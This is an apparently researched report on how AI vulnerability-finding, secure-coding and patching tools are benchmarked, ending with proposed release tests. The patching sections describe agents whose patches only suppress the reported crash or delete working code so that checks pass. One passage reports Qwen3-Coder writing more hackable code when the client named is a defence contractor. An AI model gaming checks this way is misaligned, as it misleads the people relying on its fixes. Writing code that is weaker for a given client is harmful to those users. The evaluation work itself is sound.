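*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent 920 codebases without any description. The agent has to find, trigger and repair a flaw in each. GPT-5.4 found a working crash in 67.9% of the tasks and completed all three steps in 65.9%. But its patch also stopped the crash that the benchmark's makers had in mind in only 22.2% of the tasks, so it had apparently found a different flaw in most of its successes.

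Both numbers are useful. The higher one measures how often an agent finds something real in a codebase known to be flawed. The lower one is closer to recall, but it understates what the agent could find, because the agent only has to report one flaw and may stop there.

The budget also changes the result. Claude Opus 4.6 found a crash in 39.7% of tasks with a limit of $10 per task, and in 66.3% without the limit. The limit favours models that cost less per token, so a ranking under it partly reflects price.

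### Did the model already know the flaw?

PrimeVul's split by date protects against leakage only from its own training set. If a model was pretrained on most of the public internet, its pretraining data may include the flawed code, the patch and the discussion of both.

Researchers can check for contamination by comparing a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% and 12.5%. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% on older tasks to 13.0% on newer ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had no strong effect.

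The samples are too small to settle this. For GPT-4.1, a simple 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 8 points, and 8 points would be most of its score. Newer flaws may also be harder or easier to find for other reasons.

Newer models may also remember more. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, reports in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* that it removed 63 of the model's solutions in a test of code writing because the model had recalled the original developers' fixes. The best protection is to keep adding flaws disclosed after a model's training ended, and both successors have pipelines that largely automate this.

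### What crash tests leave out

CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and SEC-bench cover errors in C and C++ programs that a sanitizer can detect, mostly memory errors. Wang and colleagues chose these errors because they make up more than 70% of severe vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But many flaws, like the logic bugs described earlier, don't cause a crash. For example, a web application may run a database command typed into its search box, or encrypt passwords badly.

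A fuzzer found every vulnerability in CyberGym, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent can find those that fuzzers miss.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* runs agents against 100 private web applications and APIs. In late November 2026, the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. Agents get no source code and must prove all four stages of an attack, so the score can't be compared with CyberGym's and doesn't measure how well a model reads code. The site's operator also sells training material for AI security.

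Results for one kind of software may not carry over to another. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes a study in which Kouliaridis and colleagues compared eleven models on four public benchmarks, which included Android apps, software for connected devices and smart contracts. No model was best on all four, and the researchers recommend choosing a model based on the type of software it will check.

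Crash tests also don't penalize false positives. An agent that submits ten bad inputs before a good one gets full marks, and because every codebase in these tests contains a flaw, no task rewards an agent for correctly reporting that it found nothing. depthfirst therefore recommends measuring false positives per confirmed issue as well.

### Realism, reliable labels and cost

Careful labelling is slow. Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, or about half an hour each. At that pace, checking PrimeVul's vulnerable functions alone would take about 3,500 hours. SEC-bench's agents are far cheaper, but they kept only the flaws they could reproduce, which are probably easier than average. Running the tests also costs money. At $10 per task, running one model once on all of CyberGym-E2E could cost $9,200, and measuring how much its results vary by chance would take several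 runs.

It may be more practical to measure recall and false alarms on different code. Measuring recall requires known flaws, preferably recent ones confirmed by an input that triggers them. Benchmarks should measure false alarms on ordinary projects, where flaws are as rare as they are in practice. These projects don't need to be labeled in advance, because reviewers can check a random sample of the tool's reports. If about 31% of the reports are right, checking 200 of them would estimate precision to within about 6 percentage points and take roughly 100 hours.

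## How should security be measured in code that models write or repair?

A benchmark for models that write or repair code has to check that the same program both does its job and withstands attack. Many published scores cover only one of the two. In one 2026 repair benchmark, checking only whether a known crash had stopped made agents look almost twice as successful as they were.

### Working and secure in the same answer

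Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that resets ten scores. The model might write any of these:

| What the model writes | Resets all ten scores | Stays inside the array |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with `player < 10` | Yes | Yes |
| Loop with `player <= 10` | Yes | No |
| Loop with `player < 9` | No | Yes |
| Empty function | No | Yes |

Only the first is usable. A test that checks the ten scores would also accept the second, and a test that checks for stray writes would accept the last two. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns against reporting security alone because a program that returns a fixed value may never reach the operation an attacker could exploit.

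Reporting two separate rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 90% of a model's answers work and 60% are secure. Out of 100 answers, 10 don't work. If all 10 are secure, only 50 of the 60 secure answers work. If none of them is, all 60 work. The share that is both can therefore lie anywhere from 50% to 60%. In general, if a share *F* of answers work and a share *S* are secure, the share *J* that are both must satisfy:

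max(0, *F* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*F*, *S*)

This range is wide enough that the usable share can fall while the secure share rises. If a new training method raised the secure share from 60% to 66% and left the working share at 90%, the usable share could fall from 60% to 56%. According to *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, earlier research found that several apparent security gains disappeared once the same output was checked for both security and function.

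### What each kind of check misses

A static analyser is the easiest way to look for flaws in generated code, but it finds only what its rules describe. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark of code written by GitHub Copilot, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, while people who inspected the same code found it in 74%. An analyser can also flag code that no attacker could exploit.

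An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. If the attack succeeds, the flaw is real, but if it fails, another attack might still work. The attack can also fail because the program is broken, which is another reason to test whether the same sample works correctly. Human reviewers can notice problems that no rule or prepared attack covers, but they are slow, and even experts disagree, as the audits of vulnerability labels showed.

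*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) combines static analysis, tests and a language model's judgement, and accepts a program only if it passes all three. This should let fewer flaws through, but it also rejects more good programs. Three independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good programs would together reject about 14%.

### Testing a function and testing an application

CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of weakness. The model receives a partly written file with the libraries it may use, a function's first line and a comment describing what the function should do. The operation described has security risks, but the comment doesn't mention security. The model fills in the function, and the benchmark runs ordinary tests and a prepared attack on the result. Each task also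 has two working reference solutions, only one of which is secure, to show that the security test can distinguish between them.

The researchers collected 100 answers per task from each of 32 models, released from 2024 to August 2026. They report the gap between the share of answers that work and the share that both work and are secure. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code worked 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working answers failed the security test. Every family of models produced more usable code than it had two generations earlier, but none closed the gap.

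These figures describe a single attempt. The study also estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If *b* of *n* collected answers passed, that chance is:

1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If only 2 of 100 answers are secure, the formula gives a score of 75% for 50 attempts. This score shows that a model can write the secure version, but it doesn't help a developer who accepts the first answer or can't tell which of the 50 are secure.

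Averages also hide flaws that return in newer models. GPT-4o, from 2024, produced no out-of-bounds reads in its working code, but OpenAI's newest models produced some. In text-search tasks, older models wrote code that looked for the exact words supplied, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the words as a search pattern. An attacker can then supply a pattern that takes a very long time to process.

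*BaxBench* (2025) tests a whole application instead of a function. A model receives the specification for one of 28 web backends (the server side of a web service) and writes that backend in a given framework. The benchmark starts the application in an isolated container, sends it ordinary requests and then attacks it. It also searches the application's files for unencrypted passwords and for traces of successful attacks.

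Security scores depend on whether they count all applications or only those that work, as BaxBench runs in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) show. In one run without any security reminder, 26 of the 28 applications worked, and 17 of those (65%) were secure. In another, an agent received a set of security requirements, and 16 of its 19 working applications (84%) were secure. The second run had a higher percentage but produced one fewer application that was both working and secure. The two runs used different frameworks and setups, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the requirements. The second run also left 10 applications without a complete security assessment, compared with 5 in the first, and a benchmark should report such cases instead of dropping them.

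### Four models on 200 tasks

A widely reported study from July 2026 found a much larger gap. Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 83% to 95% of answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*).

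According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page, the company initiated and funded the study behind the original report, *Capability Without Security*, while the research organisation kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. Checkmarx sells application security tools, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but the tasks come from two published benchmarks that others can run.

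Checkmarx's summary describes the main result differently, reporting that 24% to 36% "of that code", meaning the working code, is secure, whereas Lagonsin gives the range as a share of all answers. If 90% of answers work, 30% of the working answers is 27% of all answers. Under either interpretation, more than half of every model's working answers contained the targeted flaw.

One of the two benchmarks, CyberSecEval, uses short pieces of code. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that its own detector finds 79% of the flaws that people find. The other, SusVibes, asks an agent to add a feature to a real project at a point where the original developers once introduced a vulnerability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built SusVibes, report in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* that Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, solved 11.8% of the benchmark's 186 tasks both correctly and securely.

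These rates don't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure overall, because the tasks were chosen for a particular mistake that people have made on them and are harder than average. The rates also count only the targeted flaw, and an answer that avoids it may contain another.

Higher scores for function did not reliably come with higher scores for security. On a public SusVibes leaderboard run by Endor Labs in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness scored 84.4% for function and 7.8% for security, while GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 62.6% and 17.3%. The exact scores are uncertain because Endor Labs has reported unreliable tests in the original dataset and plans to use a corrected version.

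### Veracode's six-point gain

Veracode, another company that sells code scanners, has tested more than 150 models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. The flaws are weak encryption; SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command; cross-site scripting, in which the input becomes part of a web page's code; and log injection, in which it creates false entries in a log.

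The model completes a function, and Veracode's own static analyser looks for the flaw. Veracode checks that the code is syntactically valid but not that it works. The pass rate therefore measures only security, and an empty function could pass.

In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, with an average pass rate of 62% and a joint lead for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol at 73%. The July average had been 56%. The results for each flaw, which Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares, show a much smaller change:

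| Pass rate (%) | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak encryption | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 12.6 |
| Average of these four | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Veracode's overall average | 56 | 62 |

If each flaw has the same number of tasks, as in the spring edition, the last two rows should match. They didn't match in spring either, when the four rates averaged 49% but Veracode's headline rate was 55%. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models, but Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models. The results by flaw support a gain of about one point.

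Veracode's finding on log injection is more solid because CWEval's attacks produced similar results. Nearly all the working code from every model family in CWEval failed the log injection test, usually because it copied a message into the log without removing line breaks. The two benchmarks' results differ more on cross-site scripting. OpenAI's newest flagship avoided it in all its working CWEval answers, but the average pass rate in Veracode's test was 18%. The tasks, languages and models all differ, so the gap doesn't show which checker is at fault.

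### Do prompts and surrounding code change the outcome?

General advice seems to help only a little. In the July study, telling the models to follow good security practice raised the share of usable answers on the repository tasks by 1 to 8 points. Asking for more reasoning didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the models list the likely threats first raised the usable share to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone. Some models included the right defence in their plans but left it out of the code.

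Advice about the particular risk appears to work better. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares guidance chosen for the task with guidance about randomly chosen weaknesses. In one test of Python code, 90.8% of answers were safe with the matching guidance and 40.1% with the random guidance. The random guidance is a useful control because it also tells the model to think about security. On BaxBench, the matching guidance improved security but slightly reduced the share of applications that worked.

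*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* found that giving a model security requirements made its applications about as secure as giving it a reminder written to match BaxBench's own tests. BaxBench's creators consider that reminder an unrealistic upper limit for prompting. A benchmark should publish its exact prompt, because a hint that describes the hidden test can raise the score a lot.

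The libraries available to the model matter too. One CWEval task involves checking a signed token, a piece of data that proves who a user is. The insecure answers checked the signature but accepted whichever of several signing algorithms the token specified. This flaw appeared in 73% of working Go answers but only 4% of working Python answers, where the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before decoding a token. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend giving models secure functions to call, though they didn't test this by changing only the library.

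There is less evidence on whether names affect security. Face/Off showed that misleading names can make a model complete a function incorrectly, but it measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. A direct test would give a model the same unsafe helper function under a neutral name and under a name like `sanitize_input`, then attack the code the model writes around it.

### Patches that only stop the crash

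Repair benchmarks usually start with an input that crashes the program and check whether that input still crashes it after the repair. Suppose a score file crashes a program by triggering the faulty reset loop. Changing `<=` to `<` stops the crash, but so does deleting the reset command. Rejecting that command only in score files also stops the crash, but any other part of the program that calls `reset_scores` will still write past the end of the array.

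*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of call, it compared the count with the wrong number and left the arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still expected an array, so it treated an ordinary value as a memory address and read from the wrong place.

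The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An agent instead added a check, at the place where the program crashed, that the value was an array. The original input no longer caused a crash, but similar calls that used other routines still did. If the first argument was an array, the check passed and mruby used that array as the entire list of arguments, so the program gave a wrong answer without any error.

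### What the maintainers' tests reveal

Developers often add tests when they fix a flaw, to check that related inputs behave as intended. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used such tests to grade repairs of 112 bugs in 84 C, C++, Go and Rust projects. They rebuilt each repaired program, ran the crashing input ten times, then ran the project's existing tests and finally the tests the maintainers had added with their own fix. Pogorelec (2026) discusses this study in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*.

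| Repairs that pass (%) | Crash stopped | Existing tests | Maintainers' new tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those repairs failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones, probably because they didn't cover the behaviour the fix affected.

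A patch can fail a maintainer's test and still fix the flaw. In PHP, the function `range()` crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty array. A defensive patch stopped the crash by raising an error whenever either argument wasn't text. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')`, so the patch also broke a legitimate use. Le and colleagues call a repair that breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all". That seems too strong for an emergency, when a team may prefer to lose an unusual feature for a few days than leave an exploitable flaw in place. It is a fair criticism of a patch that leaves the flaw reachable by another route. A benchmark should report broken features and remaining flaws separately.

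The score also depends on what the agent is told. With Sonnet 4.0, instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. Each version was run only once. Grading can also count correct repairs as failures. This happened when some agents wrote their own tests in the file that the maintainers had changed, which prevented the grader from adding the maintainers' tests. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one run, before the researchers changed the grader to restore those files before adding the tests.

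### PatchBench

PatchBench uses many more inputs. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects, and the correct repair always lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. An agent that only adds a check where the program crashed is therefore unlikely to fix the cause. The researchers also moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code, including by renaming, so that an agent couldn't simply reproduce the historical patch. About 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own on the older benchmark SEC-bench, but almost none did on PatchBench. Some of the resemblance on SEC-bench may only mean that a small flaw has one obvious repair.

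To grade a patch, the researchers first fuzz the vulnerable program for about 20 minutes and sort the inputs into those that trigger the flaw and harmless ones. The patched program must not crash on any of them. On the harmless inputs it must also produce the same output as a version that the researchers repaired by hand, and it must pass the project's tests. These are the results for four of the 11 agents:

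| Tasks passed (%) | Original crash stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Normal behaviour preserved | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% solved the task, so checking only for that crash overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. It also misranked agents, since GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

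The first row also shows why joint scoring matters for repair. Given only the separate pass rates of 81.7% and 70.9%, the share of patches passing both checks could be anywhere from 52.6% to 70.9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller validation, and 41 of them added an incomplete check near the crash. Other agents' patches changed the program's normal results. In the 3D-model library assimp, Claude Code rewrote a loop, which prevented the overflow but altered the shape the library returned. In the network tool nDPI, a repair system called Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

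Comparing outputs caught errors that the other checks missed. Without that comparison, the average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher. The researchers examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and confirmed that every one was faulty. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate in Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Even among the Codex patches that passed every check, Shen and colleagues found on review that 7.1% left part of the cause in place. Excluding these patches would lower the solve rate to about 55%. However, the researchers chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, so agents would probably do better on a typical flaw.

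A team repairing a newly discovered flaw has no correct version to compare with. It can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs, but some differences will be improvements. In the mruby example, a correct repair changes the output of calls that previously returned wrong results without crashing, so someone has to decide what the program was meant to do.

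## What should a code-security tool have to show before release?

Before release, a code-security tool should have to show how many flaws it finds and how many false alarms it raises in code like its users' own. It should also have to show how much both figures change when the code is written differently or the tool runs again. Official guidance recommends testing AI models and retesting them after changes, but it doesn't cover how to test a tool that finds flaws.

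### What official texts ask for

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) sets out NIST's voluntary advice on building software with AI models. It is for organisations that develop models, organisations that build products on them, and buyers of those products. For a code scanner, these might be an AI laboratory, a security company and a bank. The three can agree by contract who is responsible for each practice.

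The guidance recommends testing every model for vulnerabilities and retesting it after retraining or adding new data sources. Anyone who acquires a model should test it before use and decide in advance when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. The guidance lists adversarial testing as one of several possible methods. It suggests only that organisations consider checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved.

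Most of the guidance concerns the security of the model itself, such as whether an attacker could steal the model or tamper with its training data. A scanner could pass every test of that kind and still miss most of the flaws in its customers' code. The guidance doesn't specify tests on renamed or reorganised code, how many times to run them, or what score counts as a pass. It also excludes deployment, when a company decides whether the scanner can approve changes.

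In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. It may give testers common terms for hostile inputs, but it is not a test standard.

European Union law is binding but no more specific about scanners. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to test the security of their software products regularly and to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of these duties apply from December 2027, and they cover flaws in the scanner itself rather than flaws it misses in other code. The AI Act, adopted the same year, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness in "high-risk" systems, a category that doesn't include code scanners as such. It also requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to do adversarial testing. Neither act describes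 a test in which a tool must find the same flaw after the code is rewritten.

### NIST's tests of static analysers

NIST comes closer to a usable test in its Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), a recurring study in which toolmakers run their products on programs the agency supplies. NIST's *Software Assurance Metrics And Tool Evaluation (SAMATE)* page also offers a public collection of thousands of test programs with documented weaknesses. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes SATE's sixth round. The toolmakers ran their products in 2018 and 2019, so the results don't cover current language models, but the method is still useful.

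The discrimination rate is the share of pairs of flawed and patched code in which a tool flags only the flawed version. Delaitre and colleagues prefer to report it alongside recall rather than combine measures into an F1 score, because tools with very different weaknesses can have the same F1.

The tools found simple bugs more readily than complex ones and did worse on complicated C programs than on simpler Java ones. Their detection rate also differed between bugs the organisers had injected and bugs that were already there. Anyone who tests a scanner by planting flaws should therefore also test it on some naturally occurring ones.

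Delaitre and colleagues warn against using their results to rate or choose tools, and advise potential users to test a tool on their own code. One reason is that half of the artificial test programs contain a flaw, a far higher share than in ordinary software. Even so, several toolmakers told the organisers that customers had demanded that they take part, which suggests that buyers can press for evidence without waiting for a law.

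### What companies disclose

Companies that use AI to find flaws tend to publish counts of successes. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos helped Mozilla find more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Like Anthropic's totals described earlier, this count doesn't measure recall, and it doesn't show how many reports Mozilla's engineers rejected.

Published error rates can be ambiguous too. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% with several frontier models, and the rate fell with training on the environment being searched. If that means 30% of the reports were wrong, precision was about 70%. If it means the models flagged 30% of safe functions, precision would be below 9% in code like PrimeVul's, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable. The first meaning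 is much more likely, but a seller should define "false-positive rate".

Results also differ between projects. Axios reports that Mythos's findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were one low-severity bug, several false positives and an issue the developers considered insignificant.

### How rarely tools agree

Two security vendors published experiments in 2026 in which AI tools examined the same code and reported mostly different problems.

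*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects with the same harness and validation process. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and findings in code that no attacker could reach. Of the 121 issues, only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by a single model.

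The models also overstated severity. They rated 55 of the issues High or Critical, but automated tests with proof-of-concept inputs confirmed only 31 at High severity. A company that blocks releases based on a model's severity ratings would often be relying on ratings that testing doesn't support.

In *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, Contrast Security compared three scanners on a 50,000-line Java application. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one with a simple prompt and the other with specialised agents for different types of flaw. The third was a test version of Anthropic's commercial scanner, built on Claude Opus 4.7. The company counted 59 distinct findings, and three of them (5%) appeared in all three scanners' results.

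The exact share is uncertain because the published counts are inconsistent. If 42 findings came from one scanner, 14 from two and 3 from all three, the scanners made 79 reports in total. But Contrast lists 36, 8 and 19, which add up to 63. Whichever counts are right, agreement was probably low.

A second test in the same study may explain much of this disagreement. Contrast ran the simple scanner three times on identical code, and only 6 of about 35 distinct findings (17%) appeared in every run. With an Opus model, the figure was 7 of about 28 (25%). If one scanner's findings vary this much between runs, two scanners' findings can differ even when their abilities don't. Echo's result has to be compared with repeated runs of each model before it can show that the models look for different things.

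*Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, similarly found that only 2 of 53 vulnerability categories were reported by all four models. These were categories of findings, not confirmed flaws, and one model examined only one of the two codebases, so it had fewer chances to agree with the others.

Low agreement between models suggests that they miss many issues. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method can estimate the total number of issues. Echo's three models made 143 identifications of the 121 issues, an average of about 48 each, and pairs of models agreed 23 times. If each model had drawn its findings independently from one pool of equally findable issues, that pool would contain nearly 300, so the three together would have missed more than half. Some issues are easier to find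 than others, which usually makes this method underestimate the total, though models that specialise in different kinds of issue would inflate the estimate.

Agreement between tools is also a poor way to filter findings. In Contrast's comparison, the simple scanner missed the two clearest real flaws, so a rule that kept only unanimous findings would have discarded both. Still, Delaitre and colleagues note that a finding is more likely to be real when independent tools report it.

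Models also could not reliably sort the findings afterwards. When Claude reviewed 523 findings it had produced, it confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9%. Contrast's engineers then found that half of the remaining findings were false positives.

Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Echo's executives argue that finding flaws isn't enough and that customers need continuous fixes, while Contrast recommends monitoring applications as they run, which is what it sells. The experiments are also small. One covers three projects, and the other's main comparison uses a single application. The results justify testing any scanner for repeatability, but they are a poor guide to how a particular scanner will perform.

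### Proposed requirements

The requirements below are proposals based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. No law or standard described above imposes all of them.

A seller should first state what the tool is for, because a claim like "finds vulnerabilities" is too vague to test. The statement should specify which languages and types of flaw the tool covers, how much of the codebase it can access, whether it can run the code, and what happens after it reports a result.

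The seller should then test the whole product, with its harness, prompts and tools, in the configuration customers will use. SC Magazine UK reports that in tests by Semgrep, the best Claude model running in Claude Code had an F1 score of 37%, and GLM-5.2 with a bare prompt had 39%. In Semgrep's own harness, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 53% and GPT-5.5 reached 61%. The models differed between the setups and Semgrep sells security tools, so the gap doesn't measure the harness alone. But the gap is large enough that a laboratory's score for a model can't replace a test of the product built on it.

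The test set should consist of pairs of flawed and fixed code, with flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. The seller should also create variants of each pair by applying the same edits to both programs without changing what they do, then confirm that the flaw is still present in the flawed variants and absent from the fixed ones. The seller should report how much the tool's performance drops on the variants, with a margin of error, and the share of flaws that the tool finds in both the original code and every variant.

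Some variants should contain false comments and false notes from other tools, because neither can be trusted when the code's author may be hostile. A tool that relies on another analyser's assurances should verify them in a separate step. Sellers of tools that write code should also test whether irrelevant context affects the code's security, for example by giving the tool the same task with different client names. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt named a US defence contractor as the client.

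The seller should measure precision on ordinary projects, how many reports the tool makes per thousand lines or per code change, and how long people take to review them. If the tool filters its reports, for example by comparing verdicts on the source text and the syntax tree, the seller should state its recall with the filter on.

Every result should come from repeated runs, including runs on unchanged code. The seller should repeat a fixed part of the test whenever the model, prompt or harness changes. This matters most for a security company that rents its model from a laboratory, because a model update can change the product even if the company's own code stays the same. Contracts should require the laboratory to announce updates and keep the old version available long enough for a retest.

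### Advice, approval and repair

How strict the test should be depends on what the tool may do without a person. An advisory assistant reports possible flaws to a developer. An automatic merge gate decides whether a change may join the shared codebase. An autonomous repair agent edits the code itself. The proposed standards differ as follows:

| | Advisory assistant | Automatic merge gate | Autonomous repair agent |
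|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious error | A reviewer trusts a clean result and stops looking | The gate approves a flawed change | A patch hides a flaw or breaks a feature |
| Main result to report | Recall, and precision on ordinary code | Share of flaws found in every version and run, and share of safe changes blocked | Share of patches that stop all known attacks and preserve normal behaviour |
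| Test against attackers | Fixed set of misleading comments and notes | Adaptive search by testers who know the tool | Adaptive search, including false instructions in files the agent reads |
| Human role | Judges every report | Reviews blocked changes and a sample of approved ones | Approves every patch at first |

A tool that assists human reviewers can be useful even with modest recall. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of flaws and the tool independently catches 40%. Together they catch 70%, because the tool finds 40% of the half that the reviewers miss. But if the reviewers check less carefully because they have the tool, and catch only 10% themselves, the combined rate falls to 46%, below the 50% they caught without it. A trial should therefore measure what reviewers find with and without the tool, as well as what the tool finds alone.

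A merge gate has to be consistent because developers can submit the same change again. If a gate catches a flaw in 80% of runs and a developer tries three times, the chance that the flaw gets through at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Even well-meaning developers retry a check they believe is wrong. The gate should store its verdict for each version of the code and require a person to overturn it. An attacker could still make trivial edits to get a new verdict, so stability across variants matters more for a gate than for an assistant.

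A repair agent needs to pass the fuller patch checks described in the previous section. If it also decides where the flaws are, it needs to pass the detection tests first. It should work in a separate copy of the code, without permission to change the tests used to evaluate it, and every patch should be easy to reverse.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a company wants to use a scanner as a merge gate and requires it to find at least 70% of known flaws. The company collects 300 recent flaws from software like its own and makes four variants of each program. In the original code, the scanner finds 240 flaws (80%, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 84%), so it would pass if this were the only test.

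However, the scanner finds only 180 flaws, or 60%, in the original and all four variants. The interval is about 54% to 65%, so the scanner clearly fails if the company applies the 70% requirement to this stricter measure. It finds another 60 flaws in the original code but misses each of them in at least one variant.

The edits may not have caused all of those misses. If the scanner finds a particular flaw in 90% of runs no matter how the code is written, it will find it in all five runs only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The company should therefore also run the scanner five times on the original code. If the scanner finds 204 flaws (68%) in all five of those runs, then about 12 of the 20 points come from chance and about 8 from the edits.

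Both kinds of failure let flaws through, but they have different remedies. The company could reduce chance misses by running the scanner several times and blocking a change if any run reports a flaw, although this would also block more safe changes. Repeated runs won't help much when the scanner consistently misses a flaw written in a particular form.

The company also has to test the 300 fixed versions. If the scanner flags the fixed version for 45 of the 240 flaws it found, its discrimination rate is 195 out of 300, or 65%.

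Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If a scanner missed none of 300 flaws in 300 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a scanner with that miss rate would get through 300 trials without a miss about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a miss is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. Testing thirty variants of each of ten flaws gives 300 results, but they are mostly repeated evidence about the same ten flaws. The 0.1% limit would also apply only to flaws like those in the test, not to ones an attacker has chosen. Even with a miss rate of 1%, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one flaw through.

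### Strict gates or staged release

A strict release gate keeps a product off the market until it passes a fixed test. Staged release starts with a small group of users or limited powers and expands as evidence accumulates. The two can be combined, but they differ in who bears the consequences of uncertainty.

The argument for strict requirements before release is that users notice false alarms, but they don't notice a missed vulnerability until someone exploits it. Monitoring after release therefore measures precision much better than recall. A company can partly make up for this by having experts review a random sample of the code that the tool passed, or by running the tool on a copy of its codebase with known flaws added.

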